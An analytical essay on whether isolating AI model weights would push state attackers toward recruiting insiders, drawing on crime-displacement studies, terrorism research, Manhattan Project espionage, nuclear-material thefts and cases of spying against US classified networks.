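They combined two statistical techniques. The first, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, so that the estimates allow for attacks that tend to rise or fall together. The second, intervention analysis, adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins. With only two types of attack, a simplified equation for kidnappings would be

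Kₜ = a + bKₜ₋₁ + cHₜ₋₁ + dMₜ + error

where K is the number of kidnappings in a quarter, H is the number of hijackings, and M is 0 before airports installed metal detectors and 1 afterwards. A positive d means that kidnappings rose when the detectors arrived, beyond what recent attacks would predict. Hijackings have an equation of their own, in which d should be negative. The effect can also build up over time, because each quarter's attacks feed into the next quarter's prediction. If d were 3 and b were 0.25, and hijackings had no influence, kidnappings would rise by 3 at first and eventually by 3 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 4 a quarter.

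| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Barricade missions | Assassinations |

The detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats as well as hijackings, so even this study found some diffusion of benefits alongside displacement.

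The embassy result is the closest parallel to isolating model weights, because attacks on people increased after embassy buildings were strengthened. The US National Science Foundation, which funded research by Enders and Sandler, reports Sandler's view that this may have meant fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. The parallel is limited because a terrorist group that wants publicity can get it by killing a diplomat in the street, while a spy who approaches an engineer outside the enclave still has to get the weights out of it.

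It is harder to establish how much of the terrorism was displaced. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama press release about Enders's work, says that other types of attack replaced hijackings one for one. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), gives this some support. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates such research, the review's pooled results from five studies of airport security showed that hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant.

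That result doesn't show that metal detectors achieved nothing. A hijacked airliner and a single kidnapping each count as one incident, and a non-significant total is consistent with a modest gain or loss. Four of the five studies also used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are closer to repeated analyses of one period than to independent tests. Other events in that period could also have affected the results. For example, the United States and Cuba signed an agreement on hijackers in early 1973, just as American airports were introducing universal screening.

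Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, Lum and colleagues found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism programme with moderate rigour.

Later researchers found less displacement. Hsu's doctoral thesis, *Unstoppable?* (2011), examined three counterterrorism measures and found that in most cases terrorists did not change their weapons, targets or types of attack afterward. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined metal detectors using a different database and followed only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. Their study found a mixture of displacement and diffusion.

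The choice of groups may explain part of the difference. If kidnappings rose worldwide after 1973 because new groups formed that had never hijacked anything, the increase in a worldwide count could be mistaken for displacement, whereas a study of former hijackers would exclude those kidnappings. Counts of attacks on AI developers would have the same problem if one state stopped hacking them while another, for unrelated reasons, began recruiting their staff.

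Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, did not find that attacks on American targets abroad rose as security measures introduced after September 11, 2001 made targets at home harder to reach. Such a rise would be expected if terrorists had simply changed location. They concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets both inside and outside the United States. Their data include only attacks that were begun, so a group that tried to switch to targets abroad but failed before starting an attack would look the same as one that never tried.

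### Payment fraud

Card and cheque fraud is a useful comparison because the offenders want money and have several ways to steal it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites two cases in which blocking one method led to no visible rise in others. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence that offenders moved to other plausible crimes. In New York and Los Angeles, tighter security at cash machines in the early 1990s reduced crime at the machines without a shift to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. However, robbing a bank takes much more nerve than robbing someone at a cash machine, so these offenders may have had no close substitute.

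Fraudsters had a much closer substitute when the United Kingdom adopted chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s. Before then, a criminal could copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and sign for purchases in a shop. The chip is far harder to copy, and the customer also has to enter a secret number. Neither protects a "card-not-present" payment, in which the customer gives the card details by phone or online. A criminal could also use a copied stripe in a country where shops didn't yet check the chip.

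Card-not-present losses rose in the first years after the change, but they were already rising before it, and online shopping was growing rapidly throughout. This makes the rise a less clear case of displacement than people often claim. Suppose, for illustration, online card spending grows from £10 billion to £30 billion while online fraud grows from £100 million to £200 million. Fraud has doubled, but it has fallen from 1p to about 0.67p per pound spent. If it had stayed at 1p, growth in shopping alone would have raised losses to £300 million.

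The lower rate doesn't rule out displacement either. If criminals had not moved over from shops, retailers' better online checks might have cut fraud to 0.4p per pound, or £120 million. In that case £80 million of the £200 million would be displaced fraud. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a comparison country with similar growth in online shopping and similar online security, but without chip cards.

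Counts of insider cases at AI developers would have the same problem. If a developer doubles its staff while it isolates its weights, the number of cases could double even if the state makes no extra effort to recruit insiders. A better measure would be cases per employee with access, compared with the same figure at a developer that grew at a similar rate but did not isolate its weights.

### How a state differs from these attackers

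The table gives broad judgements about typical attackers, and individual cases vary.

| | Burglar or street dealer | Terrorist group | Card fraudster | State seeking weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Often low | High, though arrests can end it | High while it pays | High, potentially for many years |
| Budget | Very small | Limited | Modest, paid for by earlier fraud | Up to $1 billion in RAND's highest class |
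| Alternative targets | Many, often nearby | Many that bring similar attention | Millions of cards | Few equivalent models |
| Value of one target | Low | Varies, but usually replaceable | Low | Very high if the model is ahead of its rivals |

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and what other opportunities they have. Career criminals are more likely than casual ones to carry on after a setback, and more willing to learn new skills. Many offenders in the crime studies had weak motives. When police closed down a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade because they had only taken it up as an easy way to make money. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented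 a burglary.

A leading state, by contrast, can stay motivated for years and already employs people who recruit agents, so it can change method without learning an unfamiliar trade. It also has more reason than a burglar to change its method instead of its target, because there are few equivalent models to turn to. The 22% figure for tactical displacement therefore probably understates how readily such a state would change its method. Most evaluations add to this understatement by following offenders for only a short time, while a state may need years to place someone inside a developer.

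Some of the mechanisms behind diffusion also look weaker for a state. Offenders in Jersey City avoided streets that rivals controlled, and a shoplifter may overestimate how many shops have new cameras. A state can investigate a developer's defences before it decides, although an intelligence service that finds unusually strict network security might reasonably suspect that the staff are closely watched too.

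These findings don't provide a displacement rate for states. They support expecting more displacement than the crime average, but the mixed results on terrorism are a reason not to treat displacement as certain, even among determined groups.

### What displacement does to the benefit

Displacement cancels the benefit of a defence only if the attacker does as well on the new route as on the old one. Suppose a state makes ten independent remote attempts to steal a developer's weights, each with a 10% chance of success. Isolation then blocks that route completely, and the state moves all ten attempts to people and hardware, where each has a 4% chance. That is more displacement than almost any crime study has found, but the chance of at least one theft still falls from 65% to 34%.

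The benefit is less secure than for burglary, where each prevented crime spares a household even if others are burgled, because a state needs to copy the weights only once. With 50 attempts, the expected number of thefts falls from five to two, the same 60% reduction as with ten attempts. But the chance of at least one theft falls only from about 99% to 87%. Making each attempt harder therefore helps less against a more persistent state, unless the developer can also limit the number of attempts.

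The main gain from isolation may then be delay. At a 10% chance per attempt, the state would need ten attempts on average to succeed, and at 4% it would need 25. If it can try once a month, isolation postpones the theft by an average of 15 months, by which time the developer may have a newer model and the stolen one may be worth less.

The calculation leaves out harm to the people the state approaches. Weights stolen through an engineer are worth as much to the state as weights stolen over a network, but the engineer may have faced blackmail or threats. A developer could reduce its risk of theft but increase the danger to its staff, much as stronger embassies may have increased the danger to diplomats.

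## What nuclear espionage and nuclear theft show

The offenders in those studies rarely had state backing. Nuclear weapons programmes, by contrast, have faced a state willing to work for years on a single target. They have had to protect both the knowledge of how to build a bomb and the uranium or plutonium needed to build it. These two kinds of theft need separate treatment because knowledge can be copied without taking the original, whereas a thief has to carry material out of the building.

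### The isolation of Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, put its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a nine-and-a-half-foot fence around the technical area, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community. Military police guarded the gates. From December 1943 censors read residents' private mail, and until late 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency.

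The project also compartmentalised information, giving each worker only what the job required. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, estimates that about 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian programmes. Only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union information of sweeping importance, and many of the rest didn't know their work had anything to do with bombs.

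Isolation inside the laboratory was looser. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to talk freely and started a weekly colloquium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought there was too much discussion, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians to the colloquium. Night patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week. Across the project, counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, but agents had to investigate them in case they led to a spy.

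These defences were built mainly against Germany and Japan, and according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), no spy from either country got into the project. Part of that success came from hiding the project's existence, which an AI developer with paying customers can't do. The Soviet Union got spies past the same defences, largely because it had sympathisers in America and Britain.

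### How three spies at Los Alamos began

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in Britain's atomic programme, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941, before Los Alamos existed. When he later joined the British team in America, Britain vouched for him and the Manhattan Project made no further inquiries. He first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and was one of three Britons with complete access to that research. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Carr and McGehee (2021) judge in *The fourth atomic spy* that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had done much to develop it. In that design, explosives crush a core of nuclear material. He handed papers in person to a courier, Harry Gold, so the mail censors had nothing to intercept.

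Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, also volunteered, in November 1944, and passed on data about implosion. Fuchs's material was fuller, but Hall's helped to confirm it, and neither man knew the other was a spy. A state that can't yet test a stolen design has good reason to want a second source.

The Soviet side made the first approach to David Greenglass, an Army machinist. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a ring of engineers who spied for Moscow, and Greenglass's wife passed on the request. By the Joint Committee's account, Greenglass didn't realise he was working on an atomic bomb until she told him. His recruiters already knew the purpose of the project, which compartmentalisation had hidden from him.

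Greenglass made moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, which direct the blast inward. He supplied sketches, a list of scientists and the names of people who might agree to spy. When a Soviet official asked for a formula used in the lenses, he couldn't provide it. Gold later suggested visiting him again, but his superior replied that it wasn't worth the trouble. Soviet intelligence still thought Greenglass could be useful in a better job, and after he left the Army in 1946 it offered to pay for a degree at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research. The university rejected him.

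The Department of Energy concludes that most of the Manhattan Project's spies were volunteers with ideological motives. A volunteer may come forward whether or not a state is recruiting harder, so a run of such cases at an AI developer could reflect its employees' politics more than an attacker's shift toward insiders.

Soviet intelligence also sought out recruits. Its officers in Canada approached Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, because they knew he was both a communist and a senior atomic scientist. Other approaches failed, and the record includes some of them, although failed attempts are usually the hardest to count. In 1943 American counterintelligence discovered attempts to contact physicists at Berkeley, put the scientists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted into the military and posted away from sensitive work. In early 1944 several employees of the project's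 Chicago laboratory lost their jobs on suspicion of passing secrets.

Compartmentalisation made most of the 200,000 workers nearly useless to a spy service, but it did not prevent disloyalty among the few hundred who remained useful. The Joint Committee places all four of the spies it studied in that small group: Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. If the group had 300 members and four spies had been distributed at random across the whole workforce, the chance of finding at least one of them in the group would have been about 0.6%.

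So access and spying were correlated, and there are several possible reasons. Soviet officers chose May for his access, though Fuchs and Hall volunteered. Physicists of that generation may also have been unusually sympathetic to communism, though the Committee rejects the idea that scientists as a group were more vulnerable. And investigators had most reason to pursue people who could have done serious damage, so a disloyal clerk with little to report might have escaped notice.

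Even at this heavily investigated site, the list of spies took decades to compile. In 1951 the Committee could name two at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. The public learned about Hall in the mid-1990s, when the American government released the Venona decrypts, Soviet intelligence messages that its codebreakers had read. Historians confirmed a fourth spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, in 2019, although the FBI had known about both Hall and Seborer since the 1950s. Soviet intelligence itself never identified a stranger who left a package of secret project documents at its New York consulate in 1944.

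### Did isolation move Soviet effort to people?

These cases show that people can defeat isolation, but not that isolation pushes a state from one route to another. No computer network led into Los Alamos, so Soviet intelligence had no remote route to lose. It had also started recruiting before the fences went up. It first heard of British and American discussions about a bomb in September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, who worked for a British official. That was almost a year before the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the project.

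The nearest equivalent to a remote route was the scientific literature, which a physicist in Moscow could read without anyone's help. In 1940 an American scientific committee persuaded most researchers to withhold papers on uranium fission. The timing is consistent with displacement, in which losing this source would have led Soviet intelligence to recruit scientists it would otherwise have left alone. But Soviet intelligence was already spying on both countries on a large scale, and news that someone might build an atomic bomb was reason enough to look for sources in the programme.

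Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that nuclear papers had stopped appearing in the journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin. An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing one line of research could send the same kind of signal, the risk Bier raised in theory.

Estimates of the damage also don't measure the effect of isolation. The Department of Energy thinks that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the Joint Committee put the minimum at 18 months. Both estimates compare what happened with a world without spies. Judging isolation would require a comparison with a world in which the spies worked at an open laboratory, where Greenglass might have learned much more and a Soviet agent might not have needed an insider.

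### Thefts of bomb material

The best-known claim about nuclear insiders is that they committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known (Bunn and Sagan, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, 2014). In the remaining cases nobody noticed that anything was missing, and Bunn and Sagan infer, rather than observe, that insiders were responsible for those too. The inference is reasonable, since someone who removes material unnoticed probably works at the facility.

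Other versions of the claim are slightly weaker. A US government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), says "almost all known cases", and Bunn's *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security* (2023) says "nearly all".

These statements are based on a small number of thefts. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who study nuclear smuggling, counted six thefts of weapons-usable material and attributed every credible one to insiders. A broader list of thefts and attempts at former Soviet sites between 1992 and 1998 has seven entries, and insiders were responsible for six. One more or one fewer outsider would change the insider percentage considerably.

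Seizures are more numerous. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed 181 incidents of nuclear trafficking by the end of 2001, 17 of them involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium, either of which can fuel a bomb. However, a seizure often reveals who was carrying the material but not who stole it. The table draws on Bunn and Sagan, Atomic Archive and The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*.

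| Case | Material | People involved | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | An engineer at the Luch plant | Chance arrest at a railway station |
| Andreeva Guba, Russia, 1993 | 1.8 kg of highly enriched uranium | Two naval servicemen | Arrest before they could smuggle it abroad |
| Munich, 1994 | About 0.4 kg of plutonium | Smugglers from Colombia and Spain | Undercover police posing as buyers |
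| A Russian weapons facility, 1998 | 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Several insiders | Russia's security service said that it had foiled the attempt |

No routine stocktake exposed the theft in any of these cases. The police usually found material when somebody tried to move or sell it.

### The Luch theft

Leonid Smirnov had worked at Luch, a research and production plant in Podolsk, for more than 25 years. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, his job included weighing the highly enriched uranium, accounting for it and handing it out to research teams. He described the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong).

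Inflation had destroyed the value of Smirnov's salary, and a newspaper story about other people stealing 1,200 grams of uranium gave him the idea. The plant tolerated unexplained losses of about 3%, because some material always spilled or stuck to equipment. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than that and kept some of the difference. While his colleagues were out smoking, he filled a small vial with about 60 grams, wiped it clean and put it in his pocket. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony.

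He stopped after about three and a half months, when he thought he had stolen as much as the thieves in the newspaper. Investigators later measured 1,538 grams, about a twelfth of the 18.5 kilograms in the 1998 case. Bunn and Sagan describe the larger amount as potentially enough for a bomb.

Smirnov had no buyer. He planned to look for one by asking at company offices in Moscow, and hoped to make about $500 to buy a refrigerator and a stove. On his way there he met some neighbours at Podolsk station. The police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries, arrested the whole group and opened his bag. He received three years' probation.

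The plant's accounts could not have caught him, because his thefts stayed within the permitted losses and he kept the records himself. The same weakness exists at other sites that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid. Nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that police have seized appears to have come from such sites, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*.

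### Outsiders who got in

Outsiders have also broken into sites that held large amounts of bomb material. In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba in South Africa, which stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. One group got past a 10,000-volt fence, shot a man in the emergency control centre and left after about 45 minutes without reaching the uranium. They knew enough about the security system to raise suspicions of inside help, but nobody has publicly established who they were or what they wanted.

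The intruders at Y-12, an American weapons plant in Tennessee, had no such skills. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters went through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but according to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

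Neither group stole any material, so these cases don't contradict the claim about insiders. But they show that outsiders can still get into a site that is supposed to be isolated. If an AI developer neglected its network boundary as badly as Y-12 neglected its cameras, a state might have no reason to recruit anyone.

Material is also vulnerable when it leaves the site. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that nearly 70% of the thefts reported to the IAEA in the past decade took place during authorised transport. Most lost or stolen items are industrial or medical sources, which travel with far less protection than bomb material, so the percentage doesn't apply to model weights. But the drives that developers would ship under the SL5 draft standard would also be outside the site's perimeter in transit.

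### Which thieves get caught

An armed raid that emptied a vault would be hard to hide, so the absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that such raids are rare. Quiet thefts by insiders are much easier to miss, so insiders' true share of thefts could be even higher than the known cases suggest.

The bias matters more for thefts on behalf of states. Smirnov drew attention to himself by looking for a buyer, and the smugglers in Munich were caught in a police trap because they were looking for one too. An insider working for a state already has a buyer and can hand the material to a trained officer. If thefts for states have happened, the methods that exposed these cases would probably have missed them.

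The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reports that highly enriched uranium passed through the capital of Moldova three times over more than a decade, most recently in 2011. All three samples apparently came from one restricted military installation in Russia. If they came from a single stolen stock, the thief had escaped detection the whole time, while police records listed mostly couriers and middlemen.

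These thefts are also poor evidence of displacement. Many came in the early 1990s, when the Soviet economy collapsed and staff who had been well paid could no longer live on their wages. More insiders became willing to steal, although nobody had just closed a route that outsiders were using. Sudden lay-offs at an AI developer could have a similar effect without any change in its network security.

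### How weights differ from secrets and uranium

Weights share some properties with each of the things that nuclear thieves took.

| | Bomb designs | Uranium or plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original after a theft | Still there | Gone | Still there |
| What someone could memorise | The main ideas | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| What guards could look for at the exit | Papers and drawings | Radiation | A storage device |
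| Value of a small part | Often useful | Too little for a bomb | Little use without the rest |

Fuchs's case is therefore more useful for understanding the theft of research methods than the theft of weights. A weight thief's practical problem is closer to Smirnov's, because the weights themselves have to be taken out through the door or sent across the network boundary. Smirnov needed about 25 vials, while the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3 would fit on one commercial hard drive.

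Random searches are much weaker against a thief who needs only one trip. Suppose guards search one person in twenty on the way out and always find what they are looking for. A thief who carries out nuclear material over 25 trips has a 72% chance of being caught, while one who carries out model weights on a drive in a single trip has a 5% chance. To make up for this, a developer would have to search everyone, or keep unapproved drives out of the building and prevent bulk copying.

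A stocktake can't reveal that weights were stolen either, because copying them leaves nothing missing. Computers can record each time someone reads the weights, which would be a better record than Smirnov's plant had. But Smirnov kept the accounts for the material he stole, and an administrator who can edit the access logs would be in the same position.

Recovering stolen model weights also achieves less than recovering stolen uranium. Once the police had Smirnov's containers, nobody else could use the uranium in them, but a thief may already have copied the weights from a drive that the police recover.

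### What nuclear sites did about insiders, and what it cost

Nuclear sites now combine background checks, monitoring of employees' behaviour, two-person rules, searches, radiation detectors at exits, tamper-evident seals and regular measurement of nuclear material. For the most sensitive jobs, the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program requires random drug tests and annual medical and psychological assessments.

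Bunn and Sagan collect examples of such measures failing, some of them from outside the nuclear industry:

- Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, did maintenance and carried supplies at five American nuclear plants. He had told colleagues about his militant views, but apparently none of them reported him.
- In Northern Ireland in 2004, a bank vault would open only if two managers worked together. Thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million.
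- Researchers tested 120 types of seal and defeated every one without detection under the inspection procedures then in use. It took them about five minutes on average, with tools from a hardware shop.
- At a Russian institute, fumes from a neighbouring building set off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off on Thursdays. Every insider knew which day to choose.

In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts. About 10% of the crimes in the database involved several insiders acting together, but none of the nuclear security experts Bunn surveyed rated such a conspiracy a highly credible threat. Two-person rules, which Thiergart and colleagues also propose for AI sites, depend on the second person being honest and free to refuse.

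These examples were chosen because security failed, so they can't show how often the measures work. If a detector at the door deters an employee from stealing, there is no theft to study. Bunn and Sagan draw the modest conclusion that a site shouldn't depend on any one layer of security.

The total burden of the Manhattan Project's security is hard to calculate, but it required many staff and slowed the science. By 1945 the project's security division had eleven branch offices around the country. It had drawn 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool and recruited many civilians. The science slowed because of compartmentalisation. Groves barred discussion at Los Alamos of engineering details from other sites and of production schedules, although the laboratory needed that information.

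Security spending can also be wasted. The contractor that guarded Y-12 earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks before inspectors found that its managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Bunn and Sagan cite an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Some of the most useful measures, such as acting on complaints and dealing with bullying managers, cost comparatively little. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute.

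The most serious drawback of vetting may be losing people the project can't replace. In 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have links with the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, "irrespective of the information which you have", because he considered Oppenheimer essential and put speed first. A developer racing its rivals could face the same decision about a researcher who fails a background check.

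## What classified networks and breached air gaps show

Los Alamos had no computer network to hack, so Soviet spying there can't show what a state does when hacking stops working. The modern United States government is a closer comparison. It does its everyday work on internet-connected networks and keeps its secrets on separate classified ones, and the same foreign states want what is on both. If isolation pushes states towards human sources, most known remote intrusions should involve the connected networks, and most known human sources should have had access to classified information.

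A classified network joins many sites through encrypted links and has a very large number of users, so it resembles the outer network in the SL5 draft standard more than the weight enclaves inside that network.

### One government, two kinds of network

The best-known cases fit the expected pattern.

| Case | State | What the state reached | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015 | China | Unclassified personnel records | Remote intrusion |
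| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | Russia | Unclassified agency networks | Remote intrusion through a software update |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer, arrested in 1994 | Soviet Union, then Russia | Classified information | Volunteer |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI agent, arrested in 2001 | Soviet Union, then Russia | Classified information | Volunteer |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, arrested in 2001 | Cuba | Classified information | Recruited through a friend |
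| Korbein Schultz, Army intelligence analyst, arrested in 2024 | China (suspected) | Restricted military documents | Recruited online |

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, reports that hackers took the personnel and security-clearance records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of federal employees. It attributes the theft to China. In the SolarWinds case, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network-management software and got into about nine federal agencies. Officials said they had found no sign of the intruders on classified networks.

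Schultz's case shows how a state can recruit someone without revealing itself. Someone who claimed to be a consulting firm's client contacted him online and paid him for military documents. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Ames, Hanssen and Montes had all begun spying by 1985, when most secrets were still on paper and few could have been stolen over a network. Classified information is also worth more to a foreign state than most of what an agency keeps online. In the model of attacker choice, a state puts more effort of every kind into a more valuable target, so it might concentrate its human sources on the classified network even if both networks were equally easy to hack.

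States also spy through people when the target has no air gap. Of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study, 62 had no security clearance when they started, and 16 of those passed on unclassified information. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes Chinese economic espionage as a mix of network intrusions, thefts by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. China still uses insiders even though it could try to hack most companies' networks. Some of the attempts to spy on an isolated AI developer through people would therefore have happened without the isolation.

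Official caseloads don't distinguish hacking from the recruitment of insiders. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), the FBI's director said in 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours. A rise in either figure could come from more hacking, more recruitment or more FBI agents.

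The personnel-records theft also shows how one route of attack can make another easier. A clearance application describes the applicant's family, foreign contacts, debts and past troubles, which is roughly what a recruiter would want to know. Herbig lists recruitment and blackmail as possible uses of the stolen files but does not report that either occurred.

People with inside knowledge can also help hackers. Charles Eccleston, a former employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, offered a foreign embassy a plan to send infected emails to staff at American nuclear laboratories. He knew whom to write to and what sort of conference invitation they would open. Undercover FBI agents took up his offer and gave him a harmless link for the emails.

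### Who the American spies were

Herbig's study of Americans who spied is the fourth in a series from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre for personnel security. She worked from published sources and grouped people by when they began spying, not by when they were caught. Most had been convicted, but she included some who defected or died before trial if the evidence against them was clear.

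| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Worked as government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Had no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Caught before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
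| Received no payment, where payment is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

The percentages for volunteers and recruits leave out two people because it is unknown whether they volunteered or were recruited. The two kinds of recruit also overlap, because a friend who recruits someone may be working for a foreign service. Marta Velazquez, who befriended Montes at graduate school and recruited her, was already a Cuban agent.

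Contractors' share of spies almost doubled after 1990. Herbig says the likely reason is that the government hired many more contractors after the September 11, 2001 attacks and gave them a larger share of clearances. If so, contractors could have become more common among spies without becoming more willing to spy or more attractive to recruiters. An AI developer that brought in outside guards and technicians to run an isolated site might see the same rise.

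One of the contractors was Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. At a defence conference in 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student less than half his age, and they began a relationship. She asked for help with her research, and he emailed her answers that included classified information. Prosecutors never charged her or said whether China had sent her. Bishop knew that he was breaking the rules and hid her identity on his disclosure forms, but he may not have thought he was helping a foreign state. It is debatable whether he should be counted as a "recruited insider".

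Of the 62 people in the study who had no clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information, ten used what they remembered from earlier jobs, and five stole it. One of the five was Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. His job included tearing up classified pages and putting them in a dumpster in an alley, but he took a pile home and offered it to the Soviet Military Office. The company had misled government inspectors about its procedures. Network security at the agencies could not have prevented this, because their secrets were already with a contractor that disposed of them carelessly.

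The columns can also differ because what counts as espionage has changed. Traditional spying, in which someone passes controlled national-security information to a foreign government, accounts for 95% of the 1980s group but only 78% of the latest one. The rest are leaks, breaches of export controls, economic espionage and work as an unregistered foreign agent, all of which prosecutors have pursued more often in recent years. The previous study in the series, which Secrecy News described in 2008, found that two-thirds of those who had started since 1990 were volunteers and that 80% received no money. Nine years later the figures were 59% and 68%. More cases and a wider definition could explain the difference even if foreign services behaved as before.

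### Why volunteers limit what effort can buy

A state can't produce more volunteers just by assigning more officers to recruiting. In the latest group, foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 66 people whose route into spying is known. If the services had doubled their recruiting and the extra effort had worked as well as the original, they would have gained 16 more spies, raising the total from 66 to 82, or by 24%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since recruiters presumably approach the most promising people first.

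The record may exaggerate the share of volunteers, though, because they take a risk that recruits avoid by making the first contact, often with an embassy that the FBI is watching. In 2025 prosecutors charged an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division with offering secrets to a foreign government. According to the charges, he copied classified material onto a notepad by hand and left it for people who turned out to be FBI agents.

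Herbig's figures allow a rough correction. In the latest group, 19 people were caught before they passed anything on. If all 19 were volunteers, then only 20 of the 47 successful spies were volunteers, and foreign services recruited 16, or about a third. Even under that extreme assumption, doubling the recruiting effort would add only a third to the number of successful spies.

Higher pay might attract more spies, but the evidence is limited. Money was the only or main motive for 37% of spies who began after 1990, down from 63% in the 1980s. Most of that group received nothing, and none of them is known to have made as much as $1 million. But about half of all the unpaid spies in the study were caught before anyone could pay them, so the lack of payment doesn't prove that they were indifferent to money. RAND's highest class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and we can't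 tell from these cases how an engineer would respond to an offer of $20 million.

The limit also applies to a state that wants secrets from anywhere in a large government. A state that wants one developer's weights has far fewer potential volunteers. About four million Americans held security clearances in the mid-2010s, and Herbig counts 39 volunteers over 26 years, or 1.5 a year. If the true number were a hundred times higher, and 500 people at the developer could reach the weights, that higher rate would produce one volunteer among them about every 53 years.

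That rate could be much higher in a group with strong political convictions, as Los Alamos showed, but a state can't count on volunteers. If it wants a particular model within a few years, it has to recruit or place someone, and then its own effort matters much more than Herbig's percentages suggest.

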